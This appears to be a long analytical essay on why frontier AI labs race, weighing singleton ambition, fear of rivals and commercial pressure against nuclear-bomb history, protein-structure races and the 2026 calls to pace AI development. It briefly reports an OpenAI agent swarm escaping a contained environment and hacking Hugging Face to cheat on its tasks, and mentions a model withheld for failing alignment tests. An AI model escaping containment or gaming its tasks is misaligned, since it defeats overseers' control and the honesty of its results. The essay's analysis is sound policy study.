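Even if commercial motives had produced as many AI labs as fear did, the labs might have been of a different kind. Mallaby said that every one of the early AI labs began with people saying they must not destroy humanity. Founders with that worry may take more care than founders who see only a market. Fear could therefore have started the race earlier while making some of the competitors safer, though nobody has tested this.

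### Curiosity and personal rivalry

Hassabis might have founded DeepMind even if he had never thought of a singleton. When he was a teenager, his boss at a games company offered him more than $1 million in today's money to stay, but he chose to study computer science at Cambridge instead. Mallaby's book presents him as wanting to understand reality better than Newton or Einstein did. It also describes a competing wish to play a pivotal part in history, like the hero of the science-fiction novel *Ender's Game*. Curiosity is enough to explain why he wanted a laboratory, but not why he wanted it to be the only one working on superintelligence.

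AI no longer explains much of the rivalry between Musk and Altman. In July 2026 they accused each other of scamming investors after their companies launched competing models one day apart (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors*). Personal ambition was probably there from the start. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025), the interviewer told Altman that OpenAI's history looked to him like "an incredibly ambitious young man" putting himself in position to build a transformative technology.

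One way to distinguish fear of a rival's singleton from a wish to be in charge is to ask whether a person would help someone else's project succeed. A person moved only by fear should be glad to work under a leader he trusts, or at least to share control. Sutskever and Brockman pass this test. In the 2017 letter they offered Musk their equity and personal control, and were willing to make themselves easy to fire, but they would not give one person control of AGI.

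Musk and Altman look worse, since each wanted to be chief executive. Musk had said that he hated the job but needed it so that everyone would know who was in charge. When the negotiations failed, he proposed making OpenAI part of Tesla, which he ran. He also feared Hassabis, which a LessWrong commenter finds strange because Hassabis seems to have ordinary humanist values. Musk could still have sincerely believed that nobody else could be trusted with AI, the belief that produces the "saviour premium", but a man who simply liked being in charge would have acted the same way.

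If founders had not worried about singletons, Sutskever and Brockman might have stayed at Google or in other comfortable jobs, but Musk and Altman, who supplied the money and the organisation, might have found another reason to run an AI company. Ordinary ambition may therefore explain some of the entry into AI that appears to be caused by fear.

### Altman and the "ring of power"

After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his San Francisco house in April 2026, Altman responded with a blog post that also tried to explain why the AI companies had fought each other so bitterly. "Once you see AGI you can't unsee it," he wrote, in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*. He compared the effect to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts most people who touch it. The ring stood for the "totalizing philosophy" of wanting to be the one who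 controls AGI, rather than AGI itself, and he said it "makes people do crazy things".

The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* reports that Altman's solution was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring". He wrote that OpenAI wanted to be a voice and a stakeholder, but "not to have all the power". This is as close as any lab leader has come to naming singleton ambition as a cause of conflict in the industry. But it explains quarrels between companies, which don't necessarily lead them to release models sooner.

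Altman wrote the post shortly before the trial, and it suited his case. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes him as proud of having refused Musk unilateral control of OpenAI. The 2017 letter supports him on this point. In it, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had been ready to ignore the question of who would control AGI in the long term "while Sam stood his ground". They also wrote that they could not fully trust his judgement, because his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing.

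Two weeks after the post, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out the choice more formally. A few companies could hold the power that comes with superintelligence, or people could hold it in a decentralised way. Altman wrote that OpenAI would "resist" AI's tendency to concentrate power. He granted that no lab could ensure a good future alone, and expected that OpenAI would sometimes have to work with governments and other labs to solve serious problems before going further. He also defended buying "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" on the grounds that cheap and plentiful AI would bring prosperity to everyone, though a company that wanted to outrun its rivals would make the same purchases.

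Altman has consistently opposed concentrated control of AI in public. In February he told an Indian news agency that giving one company or country all the power of AI would be "disastrously bad", even in the name of safety, according to PTI's *Sam Altman on AI Democratization & Power Concerns*. In August, TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* reported that he was worried about control by a few powerful players. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* takes the same position on the company's behalf and extends it to governments and individuals. But this consistency does little to show that OpenAI will keep its promises, because in 2015 it also promised to share its technology widely, while its founders privately expected to share less as they got closer to AGI.

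PC Gamer mentions a report that OpenAI once discussed playing world leaders off against one another by presenting itself as a kind of nuclear weapon they had better invest in. If the report is accurate, people at OpenAI considered using these leaders' fear of losing to raise money, whatever they themselves wanted.

The most useful recent evidence comes from a staff meeting in October 2026, first described in The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Altman told employees that the industry had discussed an international regulator, a merger of the leading labs, and control by a single company. He called the merger the "Demis plan", after Hassabis's idea from about ten years earlier for an AI version of CERN, the European physics laboratory. He named the single-company plan after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In that plan, one developer's AI learns to improve itself,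 and the developer then uses its economic power to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips its rivals depend on. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) reports that Altman preferred the regulator and called the single-company plan "terrible".

Altman made these remarks to his own staff, which makes them somewhat better evidence than a blog post, though the head of a large company must expect leaks. *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”* ("Altman sets out three 'endgame paths' for AI"), by 龙, gives a fuller account. Some employees took the single-company plan as a dig at Anthropic, because Yudkowsky has links to some of its leading figures. Altman said that OpenAI would have to decide within a year which path to promote. He added that a regulator or a merger would need large-scale coordination, and that OpenAI could not give ground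 to its competitors in the meantime.

Altman has disowned the singleton ambition, and no private message made public so far shows him wanting to rule alone. But OpenAI still seems to fear a rival's singleton, with Anthropic now the feared rival, as DeepMind was in 2015. That fear can drive a race as hard as the ambition itself. However, OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to go public, and a chief executive with no interest in singletons would have been just as unwilling to fall behind.

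## Earlier races in which one motive was missing

Since ChatGPT, the leaders of AI labs have had commercial reasons to race as well as any hopes or fears about a singleton, so it is hard to tell what effect either motive would have alone. Some earlier races are easier to interpret because one motive disappeared partway through or was never there.

### The atomic bomb after the German threat disappeared

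The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War, grew out of fear that Nazi Germany would build one first. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never expanded their research into a large industrial programme. For about two years, the Allies were racing a competitor that had effectively dropped out, but they couldn't be sure of this. They knew that the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Werner Heisenberg was working for the Nazis, and their intelligence came in fragments from many sources. Preston (2017) attributes the Allied effort to this uncertainty, combined with fear of the worst case.

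General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, set up the Alsos Mission to find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. In November 1944 the team found documents in Strasbourg that answered the question. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, who called them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in reactor research. The United States tested its first atomic bomb eight months later.

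The project did not slow down. Groves testified after the war that Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had ordered him to produce the bomb as early as possible so as to end the war. Anyone on the project who thought something might delay completion by even a day had to telephone Groves directly. He said the work had been this urgent from the start.

One scientist, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, did leave because of the news about Germany. He writes in *Rotblat Account* that he had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb. He already had doubts by March 1944, when Groves remarked over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, but he stayed for several more months. *Joseph Rotblat*, a biographical essay, quotes him saying that he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a short cut. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. According to Holdren, in *Retrospective*,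 he was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined mainly because of Germany, and he asked some of them why they stayed. The most common answer was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all these people were a minority and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. Hans Bethe, a senior physicist at Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that he and his colleagues began to think about the moral implications only after the bomb fell on Japan (Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

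Work on the bomb was overdetermined, because curiosity, career and the war with Japan were together enough to keep people working after the German threat had gone. The reason people give for joining a race is therefore a poor guide to whether they would leave if that reason disappeared. A founder who started an AI lab because he feared DeepMind might well keep running it after that fear had gone.

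The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Rotblat was the only person who acted on the news, and the intelligence chief at Los Alamos made him promise not to discuss his reasons. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. If he had been free to explain himself, others might have followed him. The project was also close to success, so stopping would have saved little compared with what the government had already spent.

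The wish to dominate may have outlasted the fear of Germany. About four decades passed before Rotblat published his account of Groves's remark, and he admitted that he didn't have the exact words. But the Alsos team's later conduct supports his account. Shortly after the fighting ended, the team entered a German town the night before Soviet troops were due to occupy it and took away a large quantity of radium without telling the Soviets. At least some American officials already saw the Soviet Union as the next rival.

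### The American nuclear monopoly

For the next four years the United States was the only nuclear power, which gave it something like the opportunity that people imagine the first superintelligence would have. But it never fought the preventive war that John von Neumann and others favoured.

The restraint is real, but it may be weak evidence of what a government would do with a decisive lead, because American leaders didn't feel they had one. According to a history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, the United States was rapidly demobilising its conventional forces and thought Soviet troops threatened Europe. It kept the bomb partly to make up for that weakness.

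American leaders also thought they had more time than they did. The historian Houghton writes that scientists, soldiers and intelligence analysts agreed that the Soviet Union couldn't have a bomb before 1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. A president who believed the monopoly would last until 1953 didn't need to decide in 1948 whether to exploit it. A few years earlier, the Americans had made the opposite mistake and believed that Germany was well ahead of them. Both errors matter for AI, because a government or lab will rush for no reason if it overestimates a rival and may waste its lead if it underestimates one.

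Instead of exploiting its nuclear monopoly, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes it as the first formal American proposal for international control of nuclear energy. The financier Bernard Baruch presented it to the United Nations in June 1946. The plan included automatic punishment for violations, which went much further than the American recommendations Baruch had built on (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The United States promised to eliminate its stockpile, but only after an international authority was able to ensure that no other state could build a bomb.

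The order of these steps was the difficulty, because the Soviet Union would have had to give up its programme while the United States still had its bombs, and then rely on a later American government to keep the promise. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly in October that the plan was a way to preserve the American monopoly. He warned that other countries might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs, "and perhaps something else".

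The Soviet Union did not reject inspection outright. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes cables between Molotov and Stalin from late 1946. A Soviet scientific adviser had complained that his country looked as if it opposed all verification, and in November Stalin approved a call for permanent international control of atomic energy. Holloway doubts that this shows any real wish for an agreement. Stalin also wanted to keep the United States from benefiting politically from its monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding counter-proposal helped him do that. On the UN commission, ten members voted for a report that contained Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan, which had failed by early 1947.

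### Whether Stalin feared American intentions or American bombs

The dates suggest that the bombs themselves mattered more. Stalin launched his crash programme in August 1945, the month the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Baruch made his offer ten months later, so its failure can't have started the programme, and the offer didn't slow it. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviet Union at the UN, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman wouldn't give up his either. Gromyko was speaking with hindsight, but his judgement fits the dates.

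Intentions may still have mattered. Stalin might have hurried less if Britain had been the only nuclear power, or if the Americans had offered to destroy their bombs first. Nobody made that offer, so it is unknown whether he would have accepted it. The episode shows that a promise of good behaviour had little effect on a rival while the side making it could still break it.

The United States did not try to use the bomb to rule the world, but Soviet fear that it would may have been as strong as ever, and American restraint did nothing to remove it. It would therefore be a mistake to count the Soviet programme as a race without any fear of domination. Stalin didn't need that fear to want a bomb, though. A hostile power had atomic weapons and his country had none, which is reason enough for an ordinary security-seeking state.

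Intentions could matter more with AI than they did with the atomic bomb, because nobody has seen an AI system that could disarm a great power, whereas everyone could see what the bomb did in August 1945. Governments and labs have to guess whether such a system is possible and whether their rivals are trying to build it, partly from what those rivals say and how they organise their work. Stalin could largely ignore American statements because he had better evidence, but a Chinese official trying to work out what OpenAI or Washington wants from superintelligence has much less evidence to use.

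The Soviet Union also had four years to catch up, and a rival might have much less time if AI speeds up AI research.

### Races to publish first

Some fear of domination was always present in the two nuclear cases, but it is absent from the races to determine protein structures that Hill and Stein studied. The winner of such a race gets credit and perhaps a better job, and the loser carries on working. Their data come from the Protein Data Bank, a worldwide archive of protein structures.

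Hill and Stein studied 20,434 structures, each the first deposited for its protein. To estimate how attractive a protein was before anyone solved it, they predicted how many citations its paper would receive in three years. The prediction used only features that researchers could see in advance, such as the protein's type, its source organism and the number of earlier papers about it. It explained about 18 per cent of the variation in actual citations. They measured speed as the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the finished structure. They measured quality by combining three technical measures that the archive calculates or checks itself, so a team can't exaggerate them.

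They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th. The more attractive proteins were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race, on a base of about 6 per cent. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, and the results were 0.7 standard deviations worse. Individual researchers did poorer work on their more attractive proteins, so careless people choosing popular topics can't fully explain the difference in quality.

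Attractive proteins might be harder to solve. Hill and Stein first adjusted for protein size, which is a good predictor of difficulty, but this reduced the effect on quality by only about 10 per cent. They then compared other labs with structural-genomics groups, which have public funding to solve a wide variety of proteins and care much less about being first. These groups publish papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other labs. If difficulty explained the pattern, the pattern should be equally strong in both kinds of lab.

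| More attractive proteins, compared with less attractive ones | Other labs | Other labs, after subtracting the pattern in structural-genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 2.5 months shorter | more than 4 months shorter |
| Quality (standard deviations) | 0.7 lower | 0.4 lower |

So competition seems to explain more than half of the loss of quality. The share could be higher, because the structural-genomics groups may care a little about priority too. Quality was about the same in both groups for the least attractive proteins, and differed only as the proteins became more attractive.

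This comparison comes closer than any other in these races to measuring how much one motive adds. One group of scientists had most of the usual motives but little of the wish to be first. They finished a structure in about 0.6 years on average, compared with 1.7 for other labs, partly because they rarely wrote papers and chose simpler proteins. Unlike the other labs, they didn't cut corners as the prize rose. A bigger prize changed how carefully scientists worked more than it changed staffing, which rose only from about 4.5 to 4.75 people per structure.

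Hill and Stein also ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists. They asked each to imagine a project and told some that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing, and others that a rival was unlikely. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months, and the rest in 17. Those expecting a rival also planned slightly fewer checks, a drop of 3.4 per cent on an index of six. A survey of 8,237 scientists found the same tendencies in most of the ten fields it covered. The projects were imaginary, however, and people may not like to admit that they would skip checks.

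The stakes in these races are modest, so people will evidently hurry for much less than a singleton. Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that the races are not winner-take-all, and that scientists who lose one are only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish their work.

But other biologists can correct a rushed protein structure. Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work, at about $120,000 per structure, has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. If a rushed AI system caused a catastrophe, people might have no chance to redo the work.

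### Whether ordinary stakes are enough

The protein races support Geoffrey Hinton's view that a race doesn't need a grand ambition, at least where haste is concerned, but they don't support the stronger claim that a grand ambition would add nothing. Quality kept falling as the prize grew, but the most attractive proteins in the comparison were expected to reach only the 63rd percentile for citations, so nobody can extrapolate the trend to a prize like control of the world. The effect might keep growing, or it might level off once competitors could not lower quality any further.

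Protein races also don't show that ordinary stakes would lead anyone to fund a project as large as the Manhattan Project. The Soviet programme comes closer, since the state's wish for protection was probably enough reason to fund a crash effort. But nobody can separate that wish from Stalin's fear of what the Americans might do with their nuclear monopoly.

### Whether the motive matters more at the start

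The American bomb is the best historical evidence that fear of a rival's dominance matters more at the start of a race than later. Fear of a German bomb helped to launch the project, but the news that there was no such bomb did almost nothing to stop it. Without that fear, physicists such as Rotblat might never have joined, and the United States might not have built a bomb before the war ended. Stalin would then not have had the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki to react to in August 1945. The mistaken fear of a German bomb thus helped to create both the American and Soviet programmes, much as Musk's fear of DeepMind helped to create OpenAI. At Los Alamos, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr sometimes talked with Rotblat about the arms race he expected between East and West.

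The argument depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. American physicists knew that a bomb might be possible, and the war with Japan alone might have led the government to try to build one, starting a year or two later than it did.

AI companies also have more opportunities to change course than the Manhattan Project did. In late 1944 the project had one goal left, and it was months away. For each new model, an AI company has to decide how much to spend and how long to test, so losing a motive late could still affect many decisions. Commercial motives would limit the effect on spending, but the protein races suggest that the effect on how careful companies are could be larger.

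The leaders of a lab founded out of fear, or simply to make money, could also develop an ambition to dominate later if they came to believe they could gain a decisive lead.

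## What giving up singleton aims would change

A lab or government can give up a singleton ambition by announcing that it doesn't want to dominate, by changing its structure so that nobody inside it could dominate, or by letting outsiders check. These options differ greatly in how much they would reassure a rival. In 2026 the heads of the leading American labs called for slower AI development, and the months that followed provided some evidence of what such announcements achieve by themselves.

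### Promises, structures and inspections

The easiest way to renounce singleton aims is to issue a declaration, as Altman did in his April 2026 principles when he wrote that OpenAI would resist the concentration of power.

A structural change removes some of the means of domination. For this reason, Sutskever and Brockman refused in 2017 to set up a company that one man could control. A lab could also give outsiders a vote on how it uses its strongest system, or publish a model so that rivals can run it. But a lab can undo changes to its structure. OpenAI began as a non-profit lab and is now a large commercial company. Publishing a model is irreversible, but it covers only that model and gives everyone any dangerous abilities it has.

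Verification is harder to define, because nobody can inspect an ambition. Inspectors could instead look for preparations, by checking how far a lab's best internal model is ahead of the ones it sells, how much computing power goes into AI that improves AI, and who can use the strongest system without supervision. A lab might make any of these preparations for ordinary reasons. But a lab that meant to end all rivalry would probably have to make most of them, so a clean inspection would be evidence that it had no such aim.

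The effect also depends on how many competitors give up their ambitions. In the two-rival contest, the first to do so slowed the race by a third but improved the other's chances of winning, so each has a reason to wait for the other to go first. If all competitors give up equal ambitions together, their chances stay the same.

A lab that races only out of fear of a rival has no singleton aim to give up, and it will keep racing until the rival reassures it.

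### Why a declaration leaves rivals afraid

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a certain lab wants a singleton. Nearly all labs without that ambition would deny having it, say 95 per cent of them. Most labs with the ambition would deny it too, say 85 per cent. After a denial, the rival should put the chance at

(0.30 × 0.85) ÷ (0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.255 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 28 per cent

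Now suppose the lab lets inspectors into its internal research, which would ruin a secret bid for domination. If 60 per cent of innocent labs would agree to this but only 10 per cent of ambitious ones, the chance falls to

(0.30 × 0.10) ÷ (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.03 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 7 per cent

These figures are invented, but the reasoning holds for other percentages. A denial is informative only if a lab with the ambition would hesitate to make it.

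Even a rival who believed a lab's denial of singleton aims would have reasons to worry. A lab can change its leaders or its aims, and a government can take it over. A lab that gives up an ambition also usually keeps its chips and models, and American offers didn't reassure Stalin while the United States kept its bombs.

A declaration can also fail to address what the rival fears. In *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critique of Amodei's case for staying ahead of China, Stefan Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Anthropic could promise never to seek domination for itself and still want democracies to keep a large lead, and Beijing might see little difference between the two aims.

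### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a more specific promise in the Charter, its April 2018 statement of principles. If a project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

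In the enmity model's terms, this was a promise of zero enmity towards a safe rival. If the leading lab believed the promise, it wouldn't have to cut corners to stay ahead of OpenAI. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safe enough and close enough to AGI, so no rival could count on its help. The promise also excluded the kind of rival that OpenAI's founders had feared in 2015, one whose leaders they didn't trust. A lab that did expect OpenAI's help once it got close to AGI had an extra reason to get there quickly.

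The clause might have applied in 2026. Fortune and Axios both judged in June that Anthropic had pulled ahead, and Anthropic's founders have always presented it as putting safety first. OpenAI kept competing, and in October Altman told his staff that it could not give ground to its competitors until they had agreed on some form of large-scale coordination.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still regards the clause as binding. In his April principles, Altman expects only that OpenAI will sometimes have to work with other labs before going further. OpenAI could argue that nobody is close enough to AGI yet, or that Anthropic is the wrong project to help. Either argument might be right, but rivals can't plan around the promise if only OpenAI decides what its conditions mean.

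In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely and would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This promise has the same weakness, because Anthropic would also be the judge of whether it can build AI safely.

### The calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they didn't ask for an immediate one.

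The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's first researchers. They said that each company and each country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". That pressure could equally come from fear of losing customers, losing military strength or a rival's singleton, so the statement is good evidence that people inside the labs feel pressure but poor evidence of its source. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

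Two events made the subject more urgent. Over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on their tasks. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives.

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's, with greater abilities, could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

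1. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever others did.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

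The other leaders answered within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. Hassabis thought the details needed work but the direction was correct. Altman also said in an interview released that day that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do.

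The lab leaders endorsed a slower race, but none of them gave up an ambition to control the first superintelligence or admitted to having one. If the race then slowed, that wouldn't show that singleton ambitions had been driving it, and those ambitions might still matter if it didn't slow. The episode is a better test of the narrower question of whether a public change of position by lab leaders is enough to change what the labs do.

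### Why nobody slowed down alone

Amodei argued that a coordinated strategy would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". His two reasons for coordination were therefore the ordinary ones of business and national security. Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, gave the same diagnosis in the council's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. He called the labs' position a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

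Sceptics thought business was the whole explanation. David Sacks, by then a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their proposal was a bid to shape regulation in their favour. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described the industry as a race for market share and investors' cash, which Anthropic was winning. In his newsletter the same day, he pointed out that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, which went ahead two months later.

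Amodei's comments on China come closer to fear of a rival's singleton. He wrote that democracies should slow down only as far as American companies' lead over authoritarian states allows, because beyond that point projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead and create "significant national security risk". In November he rejected a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Someone who thought second place was tolerable would have less reason to treat the lead as a hard limit.

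If American labs are six months ahead, they can delay any given capability by at most six months before a Chinese lab that hasn't slowed down gets there first. At three-quarters of their normal speed, they would use up that lead in two years. Amodei hoped that slowing down would buy "an extra year or two", but an agreement among democracies can't achieve that unless their lead is at least that long or Chinese developers slow down too. They might, since they learn from American models, and he wants export controls to hold them back further. Otherwise he needs Beijing's cooperation, and his plan to keep China behind gives Beijing a reason to refuse.

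Anthropic has another reason to stay ahead. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices because recruits and customers like them. He admits that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence so that it can lead on safety, and that it draws others into both races, although by Amodei's own account it could still influence them from second place. This motive doesn't depend on wanting a singleton or money, so a lab that sincerely gave up any aim of domination could keep racing because of it.

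### How investors and Washington reacted

Chipmakers' shares fell on Monday 14 September, the first day of trading after the essay. Nvidia lost 3.4 per cent, or $177 billion of market value, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股* (2026) ("'AI slowdown' talk hits chip stocks"). ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, lost 7 per cent. The Japanese investor SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest backers, lost 10 per cent, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026) ("US tech leaders call for slower AI development, AI shares fall worldwide"). But SoftBank's shareholders had also just learned that OpenAI was putting off its listing.

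These falls were modest for an industry whose leaders had all just called for a slower pace. A tech-heavy Nasdaq index fund fell only 0.5 per cent, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). In late August, a single sales forecast had added $442 billion to Nvidia's value, two and a half times what the calls for a slowdown removed. Investors apparently expected either no slowdown or one that would barely affect demand for chips. Nvidia's share price may already have reflected some of the news, since it had dropped about 5 per cent the week before, when Coxon resigned.

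Meanwhile, shares in Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, explained that investors were separating companies that need endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it. The Tullock contest predicts the same split. In the earlier example, each of four equal rivals expected to gain 6.25. If all four halved their effort, their chances of winning would stay the same and each one's expected gain would rise to 15.6, but their suppliers would lose half their sales. Competitors can therefore want a joint slowdown for purely commercial reasons, so their support for a slowdown is weak evidence that they have given up anything.

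President Trump dismissed the idea of a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. According to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes his refusal to his view that AI leadership is a geopolitical contest with China, and notes that Congress was divided. So even if every lab had been ready to slow down, the government that could have made a slowdown lawful and binding opposed it.

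Sixteen days later, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also backed more data centres at the event, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

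### What had changed by December

OpenAI provided the clearest case of restraint. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether an AI behaves as its developers intend. The decision delayed OpenAI while Anthropic was ahead, though apparently only by weeks, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI said the same month that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

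The calls for a slower pace may not have caused this. OpenAI had already put off an Astra launch to strengthen safeguards in the week before Amodei's essay (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). The Hugging Face hack was reason enough for caution. A company also has a commercial reason to withhold a model that deceives people, since customers might leave.

Google, by contrast, released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks by the count of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. All four came out after Hassabis had endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan, so the September endorsements didn't stop Google from releasing models rapidly. The releases don't prove bad faith, though, because Google must have done much of the work on the models earlier, and Amodei had said that pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress.

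Spending didn't fall either. The four biggest spenders had not cut their 2026 spending plans by the end of October. Companies order chips and buildings long in advance, so even a sincere change of plan in September would hardly have shown up by then.

There was more progress on inspection. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Altman had said in September that OpenAI would do the same. The White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Nobody had agreed on a limit to the rate of AI progress, and in November Amodei was still proposing one as a principle for future legislation.

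By the beginning of December, less than three months had passed since the September endorsements, and the public can see only releases and budgets. Amodei wants to slow AI that builds better AI, which happens inside the labs. A lab could have halved or doubled the pace of that work without visibly changing its products. Still, in the autumn of 2026 four rival leaders agreed in public that the race was too fast and left most of its observable features as they were. Commercial and government pressure would explain that, and so would insincerity.

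### Which remedy acts on which motive

The September accord covered controls and audits, which don't change what a winner would get. Two other remedies would, but both have to take effect before anyone wins. Prize sharing lowers the value of coming first, though in the model of shared catastrophe, second place would have to get almost half the prize before the reason to rush disappears. Dispersed control divides power instead of money, for instance by requiring several labs or governments to approve any use of the strongest system. It suits singleton motives better, because a share of the profits wouldn't reassure someone who feared living under a rival's rule.

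Embedded evaluators mainly reduce fear. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and would examine both a lab's finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

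His objection is strongest if the aim is to make a lab behave well. Reassuring its rivals doesn't require enforcement, because a competitor who learns from a trusted evaluator that a lab is keeping to its limits can relax even if nobody could punish a breach. But the evaluator must be free to tell the competitor, and a lab that invited evaluators in voluntarily can send them away just when a decisive lead comes within reach. Penalties would make it harder to send them away. American evaluators in American labs would also do little to reassure Beijing.

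Common rules address commercial pressure by slowing everyone at once. Companies could make the rules themselves, but Amodei warns that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output because, as the contest example shows, they could all profit at the expense of their suppliers and perhaps their customers. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and argue that companies can structure safety talks without one. Altman has also said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety.

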